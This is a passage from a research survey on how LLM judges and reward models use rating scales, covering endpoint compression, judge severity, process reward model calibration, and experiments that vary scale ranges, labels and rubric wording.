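
Their earlier audit of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), found that the standard deviation of a typical respondent's answers was 1.19 for people and 0.79 for models. Neither an instruction to avoid the bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between the models and the human data.

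This is only indirect evidence about grading, because a grader sees the whole answer, while these models were guessing someone else's opinions from eleven facts, such as age, education and job. A statistical model that used those facts predicted people's answers only 1% better than the overall frequencies of each answer did. With so little information, moderate guesses work best, as they did for GPT-5-mini when it had one page of typing.

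Rounding caused some of the missing endpoints, at least in the 14 "decision models" that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested. These models return a probability for each point on the scale. By default the researchers rounded the average, which gives a 5 only if the average is at least 4.5, and the highest endpoint share among the models was 19.6%. When the researchers instead drew an answer at random from the same probabilities, the spread of answers to each question came much closer to the spread of human answers for every model.

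### What Rasch models add

So far, the many-facet Rasch model has revealed more about LLM judges' severity than about their use of the endpoints.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, rate up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide, and most had five possible answers. People wrote the comments, so the models were not grading other models' output.

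For four of the questions, including those on sentiment and respect, the models' cutpoints were in the right order. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the cutpoints were in no consistent order, a sign that the models avoided some of the answers. The models may have treated these as yes-or-no questions, which would push ratings toward the ends of the scale, but this is a guess because Sachdeva and Boudol don't give the share of each answer. People also had trouble with these three scales, and the researchers who built the dataset had already reduced each to two categories.

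In the Rasch sense, a severe rater gives low scores, which on a scale of hatefulness means tolerating more. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. The difference varied by question, which a single severity figure for each judge would not show. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but less likely than their overall severity would predict to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence.

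*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to ordinary grading. Seventeen small open models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both the models and the human raters used all five scores, but in different proportions. The study does not report those proportions or the cutpoints. It also cannot show whether the models were more severe than people, because it fitted a separate statistical model to each group and set each group's average severity to zero.

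The models and the human raters differed in more than severity. Rasch estimates of each summary's quality correlated at only .37 between the models and all the human raters. The rank correlation between the larger models and the three expert raters was .69.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of items explains much of the split. Suppose a judge halves every item's distance from 4 on a five-point scale, so that a deserved 1 becomes 2.5, a 3 becomes 3.5 and a 5 becomes 4.5. If most of the answers are good, its scores will bunch near the top and the judge will look generous. On a set with equal numbers of each score, the same judge will raise the lowest scores and lower the highest. If a developer asks it to find the worst fifth of the answers, it will identify almost none of them. This compression alone could produce most of the results above, although no study has tested a single judge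 on all these tasks.

The studies agree fairly well that LLM judges tend to make little use of the bottom of the scale. GPT-5-mini almost never gave a chief executive a 1 and overrated weak applications, and GPT-5 gave a 1 to most of the clocks that should have scored 0. One of the judges of chatbots' friendliness in the *CoMPASS* study also rarely gave a 0. Results at the top of the scale are less consistent. GPT-5-mini recognised strong applications fairly well, while GPT-5 marked down most of the best clocks. LLM judges of translations often gave full marks to several versions that differed in quality.

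The rubric matters only when the judge has the information to apply it. Changing the labels from words to fifths removed the cluster of middle scores for the typists, because GPT-5-mini knew how the other workers had done. The same change largely failed for the executives. The clock rubric described every score but didn't prevent compression. Scored examples helped mainly at the top of the scale.

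Explanations based on training have less support. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models picked up people's reluctance to give extreme ratings from preference training. Rilke and Sliwka point to the flattering tone of much writing about business leaders. Neither group tested its explanation. GPT-5-mini's training did not stop it from using the whole scale for the typists.

Evidence about newer models is sparse and shows no clear trend toward or away from the ends of the scale. GPT-5.4 scored the clock drawings less accurately than GPT-5, with an average error of 0.75 points instead of 0.67, and was much harsher on good drawings. Across 33 models that rated hateful comments, more capable models tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of .52 between capability and severity). In the Lithuanian survey, the 11 newest models chose endpoints in 2% of answers and the older ones in 4%,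 a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these studies shows how often a leading model from late 2026 gives each score when it grades other models' answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol appear only as survey respondents. The closest data to a histogram of a frontier judge's scores are GPT-5's scores for 597 clocks.

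## Where the scores of reward models fall in practice

Raw rewards are unbounded, but some reward models give a rating on a fixed scale. Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, usually give a number between 0 and 1, and they show the clearest pile-up of scores at the end of a scale. With ordinary reward models, the bigger problem is that the same score can mean different things on different prompts.

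### Six video reward models

*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) plots the scores that six models gave AI-generated videos beside human ratings of the same videos. These plots are the nearest thing to a set of histograms. The table also gives each model's correlation with the human ratings, averaged over ten aspects of the videos, such as lighting and logic.

| Model | Where its scores fell | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
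|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Mostly low | .38 | .40 |
| VideoScore-v1.1 | Mostly low | −.03 | .13 |
| VisionReward | Many near the top | .41 | .35 |
| VideoScore2 | Many near the top | .43 | .43 |
| UnifiedReward | Several narrow peaks | .33 | .33 |
| Q-Scorer | Spread broadly | .47 | .35 |

The range in which a reward model's scores cluster is a poor guide to their accuracy. Scores from VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 both cluster at the low end, but only VideoReward's agree much with people's judgments. Q-Scorer, an earlier model from Tang's group, has the broadest spread of scores and the highest Pearson correlation, but it ranks third at ordering videos correctly.

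The six models have different native ranges, so Tang and colleagues converted all the scores to the human scale of 1–5, for display only. The plot is weak evidence that any of the six is harsh or lenient, because how a model looks depends on the conversion. Suppose a model gives most videos raw scores between 2 and 3, one video a 0 and another a 10. Stretching the range 0–10 over 1–5 puts most of the scores between 1.8 and 2.2, and the model looks harsh. Cutting off everything above 3 before stretching puts them between 3.7 and 5, and the same model looks generous. UnifiedReward's narrow peaks are a safer finding, because stretching a scale can't create them.

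Tang and colleagues prompted two general-purpose models to score videos from 1 to 5, so these scores need no conversion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 4.75 on 240 videos that people rated 3.65 on average, and it gave the two videos different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than people did, averaging 3.56 on about 1,000 videos that people rated 3.96 on average.

### Levels that change with the prompt

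In an early test from December 2024, Balashankar and colleagues trained a text reward model on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then scored 100 answers to each of 10 random prompts and plotted each answer's score against its rank for that prompt. They call a reward model calibrated if each answer's score equals the fraction of the other answers it beats. On most prompts the scores were far from calibrated, and the size of the gap varied by prompt.

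"Calibrated" here does not refer to the probability that an answer is right. Preference training doesn't push rewards to match percentiles, so the gap is unsurprising. The variation between prompts matters more, because a score near the top for one prompt may be middling for another. Some of this variation may be accurate, since 100 answers to a simple factual question may really be closer in quality than 100 poems, but a test without human ratings can't determine whether it is.

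*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared reward models with people by measuring how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness, this share was about zero for the human ratings but 34–64% for six reward models. People gave the answers to different prompts about the same rating on average, while the models scored the answers to some prompts much higher than the answers to others.

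Theory predicts such differences for models trained on preference pairs, because the loss does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. But three of the six models learned from ratings of single answers, which should help fix that level, and their shares were also at least 34%. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 46% and 50%. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction changed the judges' shares by less than 6 percentage points, so the differences probably come from something that answers to the same prompt have in common, such as their subject or format.

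Some of the variation in reward models' scores between prompts reflects real differences in answer quality. On an older dataset, HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of answers that each of six models scored highest. These answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for answers picked at random. Subtracting each prompt's typical score before selecting, which they estimated from separate answers, lowered the average human rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

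The score levels still don't carry over well between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46–60% of those in HelpSteer2, though this may be partly because the HelpSteer2 answers are better.

### Models trained to give a rating

The training of a rating model can itself push scores toward the endpoints. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that spreads its probability over the ratings 1 to 9. Training maximises the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer:

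P(preferred wins) = Σ p_preferred(s) · P(rejected answer's rating < s)

where the sum runs over the ratings s from 1 to 9. Moving a little of the preferred answer's probability from rating k to k + 1 raises the sum in proportion to the chance that the rejected answer gets exactly k. The move can never lower the sum, so training pushes preferred answers toward 9 and, by the same logic, rejected answers toward 1. The push fades once the two answers' likely ratings no longer overlap.

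A refined version of the training also uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each answer and steers their scores toward 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. The developers tested both versions on 200 answers, of which experts had picked 100 as good and 100 as bad. The basic version generally scored good answers above 5 and bad ones below 5. The refined version scored good answers at 7–9 and bad ones at 1–3, so its scores were more extreme and more useful. However, the test included no middling answers, so it could not have detected a model that gives every answer an extreme score.

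The refined version was also better calibrated, meaning its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. On the RewardBench benchmark, this error was 26.7% for the original Qwen model, 10.6% after the basic training and 5.2% after the refined training.

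This measurement compared the ratings with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Because it first merged the nine ratings into the three quality groups, it can't detect overuse of the endpoints. A model that gave every good answer a 9 could have the same calibration error as one that spread those answers over 7, 8 and 9.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on users' reactions to chatbots' answers instead of on preference pairs. The reactions were rated from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The model's score is the average of the four ratings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

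Peng and colleagues then checked whether comparisons are more reliable when the two scores are further apart. On a benchmark of paired answers, the model picked the better answer in 77–78% of pairs, depending on model size. In about half of the pairs, the scores differed by more than 0.2, and the model was right in 87% of these, which implies an accuracy of about 70% in the closer half. Accuracy was higher when the margin was larger, but about half of the margins were under 0.2 on a scale that spans 3 points. Some of the margins should be small, because the benchmark deliberately includes subtle differences.

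WildReward's calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. To measure this error, Peng and colleagues fitted a curve that turns margins into probabilities on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. The low error shows that the margins convert well into probabilities, but not that a score of 3 means the same thing on every prompt.

A separate test on 948 answers did compare scores across prompts, and WildReward was better than conventional reward models at separating answers that users liked from those they disliked. The test favoured WildReward, because the same automated process labelled both the test answers and its training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no such advantage on HelpSteer, where the answers WildReward scored highest had an average human rating of 3.24, within the range for the six other models.

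Models that choose ratings often use too little of the scale. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that pick an option from a supplied list, using 36 datasets with ordered ratings for qualities such as politeness and toxicity. It measured the effective number of ratings in use, a count that gives little weight to rare ratings. A model that uses five ratings equally often has an effective number of 5, while one that gives a single rating to 80% of items and each of the other four to 5% has an effective number of 2.2.

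The models' effective numbers averaged 60–76% of those for the correct ratings. On four datasets with unordered categories, such as topics, the figure was 87–102%, so the models did not favour a few options in every task. They also had no consistent preference for one end of the scale. The most common rating from one model, JEV, was in the lower part of the scale on 21 datasets, the middle on 9 and the upper part on 6. However, in the most striking case, JEV gave 66% of items the first level on a 14-level toxicity scale, although all the levels were about equally common in the correct ratings.

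Part of the compression comes from reporting only the most likely rating. By this measure, JEV's choices used 73% of the available ratings, while its probabilities, averaged over all items in a dataset, used 89%.

Training can also widen the range of scores. Tang and colleagues trained the Qwen video model on 480 pairs so that the differences between its scores matched the differences between human ratings. The standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.46 to 1.33, and their correlation with human ratings rose from .24 to .51. The model's average overestimate fell from 0.61 points to 0.16, even though the training didn't target the absolute level of the scores.

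### Process reward models

People often interpret a process reward model's score as the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this interpretation on mathematics problems. They stopped a language model partway through a solution, had it finish from that point many times, and took the fraction of completions that reached the correct answer as the true chance of success.

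The scores were usually too high. Some errors formed a peak near 1.0, so the process reward model must have scored some partial solutions close to 1 even though they almost never succeeded. Park and colleagues report that overestimation was worse for weaker solvers and harder problems. The table shows the calibration error of one process reward model on MATH500, a standard test, and on problems from AIME, a much harder competition. "Solved" is the solver's success rate on a single attempt.

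| Solver | MATH500: solved | Error before recalibration | Error after | AIME: solved | Error before recalibration | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | .28 | .09 | 0.4% | .24 | .004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | .24 | .15 | 3% | .28 | .08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | .16 | .14 | 9% | .40 | .09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | .10 | .09 | 9% | .35 | .10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | .13 | .09 | 8% | .48 | .08 |
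| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | .11 | .09 | 14% | .51 | .07 |

The claim about harder problems holds for five of the six solvers. The claim about weaker solvers fits MATH500 but not AIME, where the error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the best solver. Llama-3.2-1B almost never solved an AIME problem, so the error of .24 for its work is roughly the average score that work received. For R1-Qwen-7B, the average score must have been around .6. The process reward model was right to rate R1-Qwen-7B's work higher, but the gap in scores was far larger than the difference in success justified.

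Another of Park and colleagues' experiments shows how many scores were near the maximum. They used the score for a question, before the solver had written anything, to decide how many attempts to make, up to 64. For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, the number needed is

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of success on each attempt. One attempt is enough only if p is at least .99. With the original scores, the method made an average of 1.04 attempts per question on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. At least 96% of the MATH500 questions and 75% of the AIME questions must therefore have scored .99 or more. A question with no solution is an unusual input for a model that grades solution steps, so scores partway through a solution may be less extreme.

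To recalibrate the process reward model, Park and colleagues replaced its output layer with one that predicts low, middle and high estimates of the success rate, and trained it on solutions to 500 questions. This reduced the calibration error for every solver on both tests, and by more than standard corrections that adjust all scores by the same rule. However, Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a reward model that always predicted 0 would match the most dramatic result, an error of .004, without telling promising solutions from hopeless ones.

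### Which findings are about endpoints

Only the process reward models show a clear excess of wrong scores at the end of a scale. The nine-point reward model also gave scores near both ends, but to answers that experts had picked for being very good or very bad. The clustering of JEV's toxicity ratings is also an endpoint effect, but JEV's usual problem was that it used too few different ratings, wherever they fell on the scale.

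The results for ordinary text reward models show that score levels shift with the prompt, which can happen even if no score is extreme. Trimming or squeezing the highest and lowest scores would not correct those shifts. None of these studies tracked a reward model's scores during training, so they don't test the prediction that longer training spreads the scores out and pushes more of them toward 0 and 1 after a sigmoid.

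## Experiments that change the scale given to an LLM judge

Scores vary so much between judges and tasks that comparing separate studies tells us little about the effect of the scale. A better test is to have the same judge score the same items on several scales. Two experiments from 2026 did this and also collected human ratings. In both, changing the numeric range usually mattered less than changing the judge. The meaning of the numbers could matter more, as when putting zero in the middle of a toxicity scale inflated the scores.

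### Scores from 0 to 5, 10 or 100

Li and colleagues took 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all 150 items on each of three scales. The students left about a week between scales, so they probably remembered few of their earlier scores.

The table shows the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the average of the six LLMs' scores and the average of the 12 people's.

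| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | .853 | .805 | .840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | .905 | .878 | .928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | .862 | .832 | .834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | .891 | .843 | .857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | .582 | .463 | .567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | .565 | .404 | .476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | .517 | .570 | .470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did worst on five, but best on chatbot answers, which are closest to what most LLM judges grade. The practical differences are small: the average gap between judges and people was 11.1% of the scale's length on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. The difference between the best and worst scales is equivalent to about 0.05 points out of 5.

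Li and colleagues' experiment tests the numeric range of the scale, not the number of points on it, so this result isn't evidence that six points work better than eleven. All raters could give fractions on every scale, so a rater who used one decimal place had 51 possible scores on 0–5, 101 on 0–10 and 1,001 on 0–100.

### Doubts about the 0–10 result

Some of the difference between scales could be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about .80 to .89 for the 0–5 result and .74 to .86 for the 0–10 result. These intervals overlap, but the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests because both scales were applied to the same items. The exceptions are based on only 25 items each, and the interval for the .570 on chatbot answers is about .2 to .8.

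Li and colleagues also reran Llama and Gemini at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They conclude that the order of the scales was relatively stable, but the 0–10 scale came last in only five of the eight comparisons. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale was .704 at one temperature and .784 at the next, a larger gap than that between the best and worst scales in the main result. An average over six judges should still be steadier than a single judge's result.

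The human ratings may also explain part of the dip on 0–10. People used the same scale as the judges, so the human reference ratings changed along with the LLM scores. Agreement among the six men was .904 on 0–5 but .836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women was almost the same on both. The LLMs' agreement with the men fell from .839 to .751, while their agreement with the women fell only from .831 to .805. The LLMs agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. The weak result for 0–10 may therefore reflect how a few students used that scale more than how the LLMs did.

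A separate part of the experiment used the full benchmarks to measure how well each judge's scores agreed across the three scales, after conversion to a common range. Agreement was close for toxicity (.95 on average) and moral decisions (.96), but weaker for chatbot answers (.74). For the smallest judge, Mistral 7B, agreement on chatbot answers was only .48. Some of the disagreement between scales is ordinary noise.

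### Four scales and ten models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and another 521 for toxicity. Each model used four scales and three prompts of increasing detail, giving 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt per task. Ten people rated each sentence in the sentiment set and 15 rated each one in the toxicity set, always from 1 to 7.

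The table shows the results converted to the 1–7 scale. Bias is how far a judge's average score was from the human average, ignoring direction. Error is the average gap between the judge's score and the human score on individual sentences.

| Scale | Bias: sentiment | Bias: toxicity | Error: sentiment | Error: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7, whole numbers | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
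| 0–1, decimals | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0–100, whole numbers | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff report less bias on the two finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) than on the two coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3), 0.08 points compared with 0.15. Most of that gap comes from the −3 to 3 scale. Averaged over both tasks, the bias was 0.10 on the 1–7 scale, 0.07 on 0–1 and 0.09 on 0–100.

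The judges also made smaller errors on individual sentences when using the finer scales, but rounding can explain most of this. The human reference is an average of ten or more ratings, such as 4.4, and a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match it. If a judge's errors on the 0–100 scale follow a bell curve, rounding its scores to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would raise its average error from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity. The actual errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. The judges seem to have assessed the sentences about equally well on both scales but lost some detail when reporting a whole number.

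The −3 to 3 scale has as many points as the 1–7 scale and did equally well on sentiment, where zero naturally means neutral. But it made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges probably read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Giving a harmless sentence a 0 is equivalent to giving it a 4 out of 7, which the human raters' instructions define as "moderately toxic". About one such mistake in every ten sentences would be enough to raise the average by 0.31 points.

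Changing only the scale moved a judge's toxicity bias by as much as 0.93 points when the comparison included the −3 to 3 scale, but by no more than 0.29 among the other three scales. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, overrated or underrated toxicity by an average of 0.06 points on those three, but its bias reached 0.76 on −3 to 3. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the main source of variation. But averaged over both tasks, changing the scale moved the bias slightly more (0.13 points) than changing the model (0.11). Without the −3 to 3 scale, changing the scale moved toxicity bias by 0.07 on average, and changing the model moved it by 0.15. Li and colleagues also found more variation between models than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, individual models' agreement with people ranged from .596 to .816, while no model's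 agreement varied by more than about .07 between scales.

Which model performed best also depended on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three on the seven-point sentiment scales but eighth to tenth on 0–100. Averaging the scores of three judges built on different models reduced the bias by more than a third. Averaging one model's toxicity scores across three scales reduced it by only 4.6%, again leaving out the −3 to 3 scale.

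### How far the two experiments conflict

The experiments share only one scale, 0–100. Li and colleagues found it slightly worse than a short scale, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found it slightly better. The second experiment didn't test the 0–10 scale, which did worst in the first.

Fractional scores probably explain much of the disagreement. Rounding removed detail from scores on the 1–7 scale, which Li and colleagues' 0–5 scale avoided. The studies also compared judges with different human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the same 1–7 human ratings for every judge, so their results can't reflect changes in how people used the scale. The models, tasks and measures of success also differed.

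The two experiments still conflict somewhat on toxicity. Li and colleagues' judges gave ratings further from people's on 0–100 (15.2% of the scale's length) than on 0–5 (13.0%), while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges gave closer ratings on 0–100 (about 9%) than on 1–7 (about 10%). Both differences are small, and the first was measured on 25 items. A developer who picks 0–5, 1–7 or 0–100 is unlikely to lose much accuracy, especially if the short scales allow fractions. The case against using −3 to 3 for a quality like toxicity is much stronger.

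### How many levels judges distinguish

LLM judges use far fewer than 101 levels on a 0–100 scale. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 chatbot answers in five formats. Their 0–100 scores were as varied as 7 to 12 equally common scores would be, which is two to three times the variety of their 1–5 scores. The variety depended almost entirely on the format rather than the judge, though the choice of judge may largely determine how high the scores are.

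An LLM judge that uses more rating levels doesn't necessarily distinguish more levels of quality. The best-known evidence that judges can distinguish only a few levels comes from ELITR-Bench (Thonet et al., 2024), a benchmark for which GPT-4 scored answers to questions about meeting transcripts from 1 to 10. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026) explain in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* that GPT-4's scores formed only three groups when compared with human scores: roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Since the upper half of the scale formed a single group, GPT-4 was apparently better at separating terrible answers from poor ones than good answers from excellent ones.

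Perez Tapia and colleagues chose a 0–2 scale for their own judge because of this result, but the result doesn't necessarily support that choice. Thonet and colleagues found the group boundaries after GPT-4 had scored the answers, and a judge given only three scores may put the boundaries elsewhere. GPT-4 is also an old model now. If Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges could distinguish only three levels of sentiment, using a seven-point scale instead of a 101-point one should have made little difference to their accuracy, but their errors rose by about a quarter.

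Developers who test several scale lengths often measure how frequently judges give exactly the same score, and this measure favours short scales. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use stored memories, tried scales of 5 to 10 points with three judges and 30 samples. All three judges agreed exactly on 40% of the samples with five points and 13% with ten. Three judges scoring at random would also agree more often on the shorter scale, 4% of the time compared with 1%. When *PersistBench* grouped the scores into broader bands, agreement was 70% with five points and 63% with ten, a difference of two samples.

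The variance between its judges, adjusted for the length of the scale, was lowest with five points (0.073), and it was higher with eight points (0.113) than with ten (0.088). This is weak evidence for choosing five points over ten, and it gives little sign that each added point increases noise.

The same problem affects tests of whether rewording the prompt changes a judge's answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording lowered 19 judges' consistency by an average of 0.181 when they rated coherence from 1 to 5. When the analysis merged 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the drop was only 0.074, so about 59% of the apparent sensitivity came from having more scores to choose from.

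### Letters, reversed numbers and the order of the list

The symbols attached to a rubric's levels can affect the score even when the descriptions of the levels stay the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered rubrics so that the scale ran in the opposite direction, then converted the scores back. To separate the effect of the numbers from random noise, it compared the change in scores with the difference between two ordinary runs of the same judge. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores from the reversed scale never agreed with ordinary scores more closely than two ordinary runs agreed with each other, and every judge was affected to some degree.

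Replacing numbers with letters may have a larger effect, but the evidence is thinner. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that the same item got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a 1–5 scale and 3.17 on an A–E scale. Padolsey suggests that models learn from star ratings that high numbers are good, so they hesitate to give something bad a high number. This would be a serious problem for danger scales, where the worst outputs should get the highest scores. But A was the most sexist level on the letter scale, so the order may have changed along with the symbols. The item also had no human rating, so it is unclear which score was better. In Padolsey's other tests, letters made judges only slightly less lenient.

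The order in which the prompt lists the scores also affects which ones judges give. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges treat a rubric somewhat like a multiple-choice question and favour options at certain positions in the list, which vary by model. Scoring each item with the options in a few different random orders reduced the error for most models, but it improved agreement with people mainly for the models with the strongest position preferences.

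A judge that favours options in certain positions could give extreme scores without preferring extreme scores themselves. Prompts usually list the scores in order, which puts the lowest and highest at the two ends of the list. A judge that favours the last option would then tend to give high scores, or low ones if the list ran from 5 down to 1. Shuffling the list would separate a preference for the top score from a preference for its position.

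### Detailed rubrics and harsh instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest prompt gave a brief instruction and the scale, while the longest described every point and added scoring principles, steps to follow and more examples. On toxicity, the longest prompt reduced the average error from 0.68 to 0.50 points and the bias from 0.21 to 0.12. On sentiment, it reduced the error only from 0.39 to 0.36. It may have helped less there because "positive" and "negative" need less explanation than the boundary between "somewhat toxic" and "quite toxic". Because the prompts differed in several ways, the experiment can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the examples.

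*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B agreed most with people when the prompt included both a reference answer and a description of each score. Averaging several sampled scores worked better than taking a single score without random sampling.

A more detailed prompt can also make a judge stricter. In another of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tasks, judges saw the correct answer to each of 600 very difficult questions and decided whether a model's answer matched it. In 12,000 decisions with the short prompt, the judges wrongly accepted about 330 answers and wrongly rejected about 76. In the same number of decisions with the long prompt, they wrongly accepted about 249 and wrongly rejected about 226. Accuracy hardly changed (96.6% and 96.0%), but the errors went from mostly wrong acceptances to an almost even split. The judges' own majority verdicts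 determined most of the labels in this test, which makes the exact counts less certain.

Some developers tell the judge to be harsh. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the open model GPT-OSS grade four models' explanations of 400 sentiment ratings on nine criteria, each with five labelled levels. He then added three lines to the prompt asking for a harsh but fair evaluation. The average score fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model wrote the explanations, and the scores spread out more. But the average relevance score, which had been 5.00 for all four models, stayed the same for three and fell to 4.99 for the fourth. The added lines may have had little effect on relevance because the judge found no flaws to penalize.

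The harsh prompt also changed the order of the models. GPT-OSS's own explanations went from almost tied for first to last, mainly because their coherence score fell from 4.86 to 3.63. If the prompt had only made the judge more severe, all four models' scores would have fallen by similar amounts. Overton had no human scores, so the new order could be more or less accurate than the old one.

His rubric also raises doubts about how much a demanding top label can lower scores by itself. The top level for coherence required every sentence to build seamlessly on the one before, but the average coherence score with the ordinary prompt was still between 4.84 and 4.89. Scores might have been even higher with an easier top label, but he didn't test one.

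### Showing the judge the right answer

Giving a judge a reference answer can make its scores both more extreme and more accurate. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) used 1,500 questions from three benchmarks, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Four small open models scored every answer from 1 to 5, once with the right answer in the prompt and once without.

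| | Without the right answer | With the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of right answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average score of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Right answers that scored 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

An average of 4.90 is possible only if at least 90% of the right answers got a 5. Since the answers were right, nearly all of those 5s were correct, and the more moderate scores from the first run were wrong. Someone who saw only the histogram might still suspect the judges of overusing the top score.

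A reference answer lowered the scores of wrong answers by 0.72 points and raised those of right answers by 0.99. Without it, these judges' uncertainty had pulled both sets of scores toward the middle. The results therefore also count against the idea that lacking a reference makes judges generous.

The improvement is probably exaggerated. The correct answer that the judges graded was apparently identical to the reference, so they could succeed by noticing the match. Guerra and colleagues also changed the rubric from truthfulness to consistency with the reference. A correct answer in different words would be a harder test. Tasks with many acceptable answers are harder still, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found for summaries.

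### How the human predictions fared

The experiments on human raters suggested how LLM judges might respond to different scales, and the table compares those predictions with the evidence so far. No experiment in this section reports how often judges chose the endpoints as the scale changed, so the predictions about extreme scores remain the least tested.

| Prediction | Evidence from LLM judges | Verdict |
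|---|---|---|
| Going from three or four points to about seven brings scores closer to human scores | The two main experiments had no scale that short | Untested |
| Points beyond about seven add little accuracy | Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had smaller errors on 0–100 than on 1–7, mostly because of rounding | Mostly holds |
| Ties become less common beyond seven points | Scores from 0 to 100 had the variety of 7–12 equally common scores in Gondara and colleagues' test; Girrbach and colleagues found fewer ties on 1–10 than on 1–5 | Probably holds |
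| Extra points add noise | The adjusted variance in *PersistBench* did not rise steadily from 5 to 10 points; Li and colleagues found better agreement on 0–100 than on 0–10, but allowed fractions on both | No clear sign |
| Averaging a judge's possible scores makes short scales less harmful | Averaging sampled scores improved agreement with people in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, which did not compare scale lengths | Plausible |
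| Labelling every point moves scores away from the ends | Longer prompts reduced errors on toxicity, but the results do not include endpoint shares | Untested |
| Labelling every point can raise or lower scores overall | Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts changed toxicity bias and made judges of right and wrong answers stricter, but also added examples | Probably holds |
| A demanding top label reduces top scores | Coherence averaged almost 4.9 in Overton's test despite a demanding label, with no easier label for comparison | Doubtful |
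| Layout matters less than it does for people | Xu and colleagues found that judges favour scores at certain places in the list | Wrong about order |

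## Whether a score threshold carries over to another judge, version or task

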